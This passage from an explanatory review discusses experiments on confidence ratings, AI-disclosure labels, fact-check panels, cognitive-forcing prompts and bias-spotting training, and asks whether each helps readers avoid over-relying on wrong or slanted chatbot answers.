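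These are self-reports, which can differ greatly from what people do, as the pilots in the simulator showed, but the reasons people gave are still informative. They mainly wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%), or to test how accurate the AI was (39.8%). Fewer cited concern about bias. If people check mainly for accuracy, an aid that shows them a text is accurate may remove their main reason to look further.

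Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they wanted confidence ratings but disagreed about what the ratings meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant assumed that a chatbot with a high confidence rating had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

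Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong medical answer gave 500 mg instead of 100 mg as the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a confidence rating, sources or both, and the researchers assigned high and low ratings to both right and wrong answers.

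People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave answers marked as confident 3.77 and those marked as doubtful 3.62. They also gave right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a difference. People's trust also fell further after a confident answer than after a doubtful one, so a company that puts unreliable confidence ratings on its chatbot may lose users' trust.

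The experiment measured people's impressions of a picture. Participants couldn't click on a source or look anything up, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low rating makes people check. A confidence rating is also a poor guide to slant. A model can be confident and right about every sentence on energy prices in Ruth's summary, even if the summary is slanted.

### Displays of AI use and of verified claims

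An AI label could also show how much of a text comes from AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano and colleagues asked readers for their impressions of a text's fictitious author. They then told the readers what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, highlighted those sentences and asked again. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, cite this study among those in which disclosure made a text seem less trustworthy although its quality had not changed. This kind of label gives readers a reason to discount the highlighted sentences, but they can't tell from it which of those sentences are wrong.

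Zhang and colleagues built a different display, which shows how much of a text other sources support. A panel beside the text shows, for instance, that five of five claims have been verified and lists the sources. The researchers asked 81 people to rate short passages on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the passages were fluent but made up, such as an account of silk-making under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed.

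| What readers saw | Rating of false passages | Rating of true passages |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without help, readers could not tell the inventions from the facts. With the panel, they doubted false text more and true text less. But the researchers had set the panel by hand so that it was always right, so the experiment shows how people respond to a perfect fact-checker, which it is sensible to believe. The only false passage with a panel was about matcha, and it may have been easier to doubt than the others.

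The real program is far from perfect. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A search engine finds up to three pages for each claim. The program gives each page a weight, which is the reputation of its website multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's key words that appear in the search result. A page with half of the words therefore counts for only an eighth as much as one with all of them (0.5³ = 0.125).
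3. The program has the model answer the original question five times and counts how many pairs of answers don't contradict each other.
4. It multiplies this share by a measure of the total evidence, so a score is high only if the model is consistent and the web agrees with it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged to be wrong. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the score ranks the right one higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The amount of evidence alone did no better than chance, because many web pages also support popular misconceptions. Scoring an answer took 17 to 26 seconds on average, which is too slow for a conversation, although the reader needs only a glance at the result.

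Even a panel that made no mistakes could make a slanted summary more misleading. If a summary gave only the owners' side of the mill's troubles but every claim in it was true, the panel would show Ruth that every claim had been verified. She would then trust the summary, which already looked neutral because a machine wrote it, even more and have less reason to look for the works council's side.

### Making readers think first

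Other aids slow readers down without giving them information about the text. For example, they may make people answer a question themselves, or wait, before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists and computer scientists call this cognitive forcing. Its use with AI advice goes back to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that it can reduce over-reliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such designs with a language model. They recruited 400 Americans for two kinds of problem, difficult reasoning questions from a law-school admission test and estimates of how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the reasoning questions, half of the advice was right. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw one of these versions:

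- the advice with a reminder to verify it
- the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an argument for the advised answer that never stated the answer, so that people had to work it out

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the reasoning questions when they had first given a different one.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
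| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

All three versions reduced reliance on wrong advice, although the drop with the reminder was borderline statistically significant. Highlighting and the unstated answer also seem to have made people ignore more of the right advice, though this could be chance. On this task, only the reminder reliably improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice, and none of the versions did so with the jars. When people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, many kept their own estimate, whether the advice was good or bad.

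The reminder may work less well than this result suggests. General notices like it made little difference in most experiments on reading, and the result was the best of several comparisons in one of two tasks. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a fixed reminder over time.

In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as people who saw it in full. Highlighting also took longer than plain advice, and it was the only version that made people rate the AI as less accurate. The reminder added very little time.

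People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided well. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had decided correctly. Someone who checks only when they feel unsure will therefore miss many of the cases that need checking.

Bo and colleagues point out that even the group with plain advice had done some cognitive forcing, because everyone answered alone first. They expect many people to skip this step in ordinary life. Ki and colleagues' participants also made a first decision without help. People who go straight to a chatbot may follow wrong advice more often than either experiment suggests, and may also gain more from being made to think first.

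This approach could work for slant with the right task. Suppose Ruth's chatbot asked her, before showing the summary, whose views on the mill she wanted to know. She would probably name the owners and the staff, and then notice that the summary gave only one group's views. This would take her a few seconds and wouldn't require a program that can detect bias. Bo and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because its questions had right answers and no opposing sides.

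### Learning to spot slanted wording

Training readers to recognize slant raises *d* for every text they read afterwards, with or without a tool. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, tested whether people can learn this from marked examples. In the first experiment, 470 people rated how biased they found 23 sentences from American news outlets. One group saw highlights on the sentences that experts judged biased, another saw highlights on those that an AI model judged biased, and a third saw no highlights. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlights.

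The researchers scored people's judgements with a common measure of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a biased sentence that the reader calls biased, a miss is one the reader overlooks, and a false alarm is a neutral sentence that the reader calls biased. On the new sentences, people trained with the experts' marks scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the untrained group. People trained with the AI's marks scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, but that difference could have been due to chance. The untrained group also improved from the first set to the second, so being asked about bias 23 times gave them some training too.

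In the second experiment, 846 people read pairs of articles about gun restrictions with different kinds of marking, and then looked for biased wording in an unmarked article about the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope. Underlining the exact biased phrases worked best. Highlighting whole sentences helped only when the phrases were not underlined. Marking phrases as typical of the left or the right made people slightly worse at finding biased wording, although it helped them judge which of the two training articles was more biased. The political labels may have led people to focus on which side an article was on rather than on its wording.

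The scores don't show clearly whether the training made people more perceptive or just more suspicious. If half of the sentences are biased, someone who calls every sentence biased gets a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. Spinde and colleagues could have separated the two by reporting sensitivity and criterion. They also tested people straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The training was short, since the whole first experiment took about 12 minutes. It would take far less time than checking every text if the benefit lasted for months, but not if it faded by the next day.

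This is the only aid tested in these experiments that targets slant, and it covers only slant in wording. A reader with this training might notice that in one summary the owners "explain" while the works council "claims". The summary Ruth first read leaves out the works council, so it has no such contrast to notice. To find an omission, readers need to know what a fair account would include, so examples that teach this skill would have to show the full article next to the summary.
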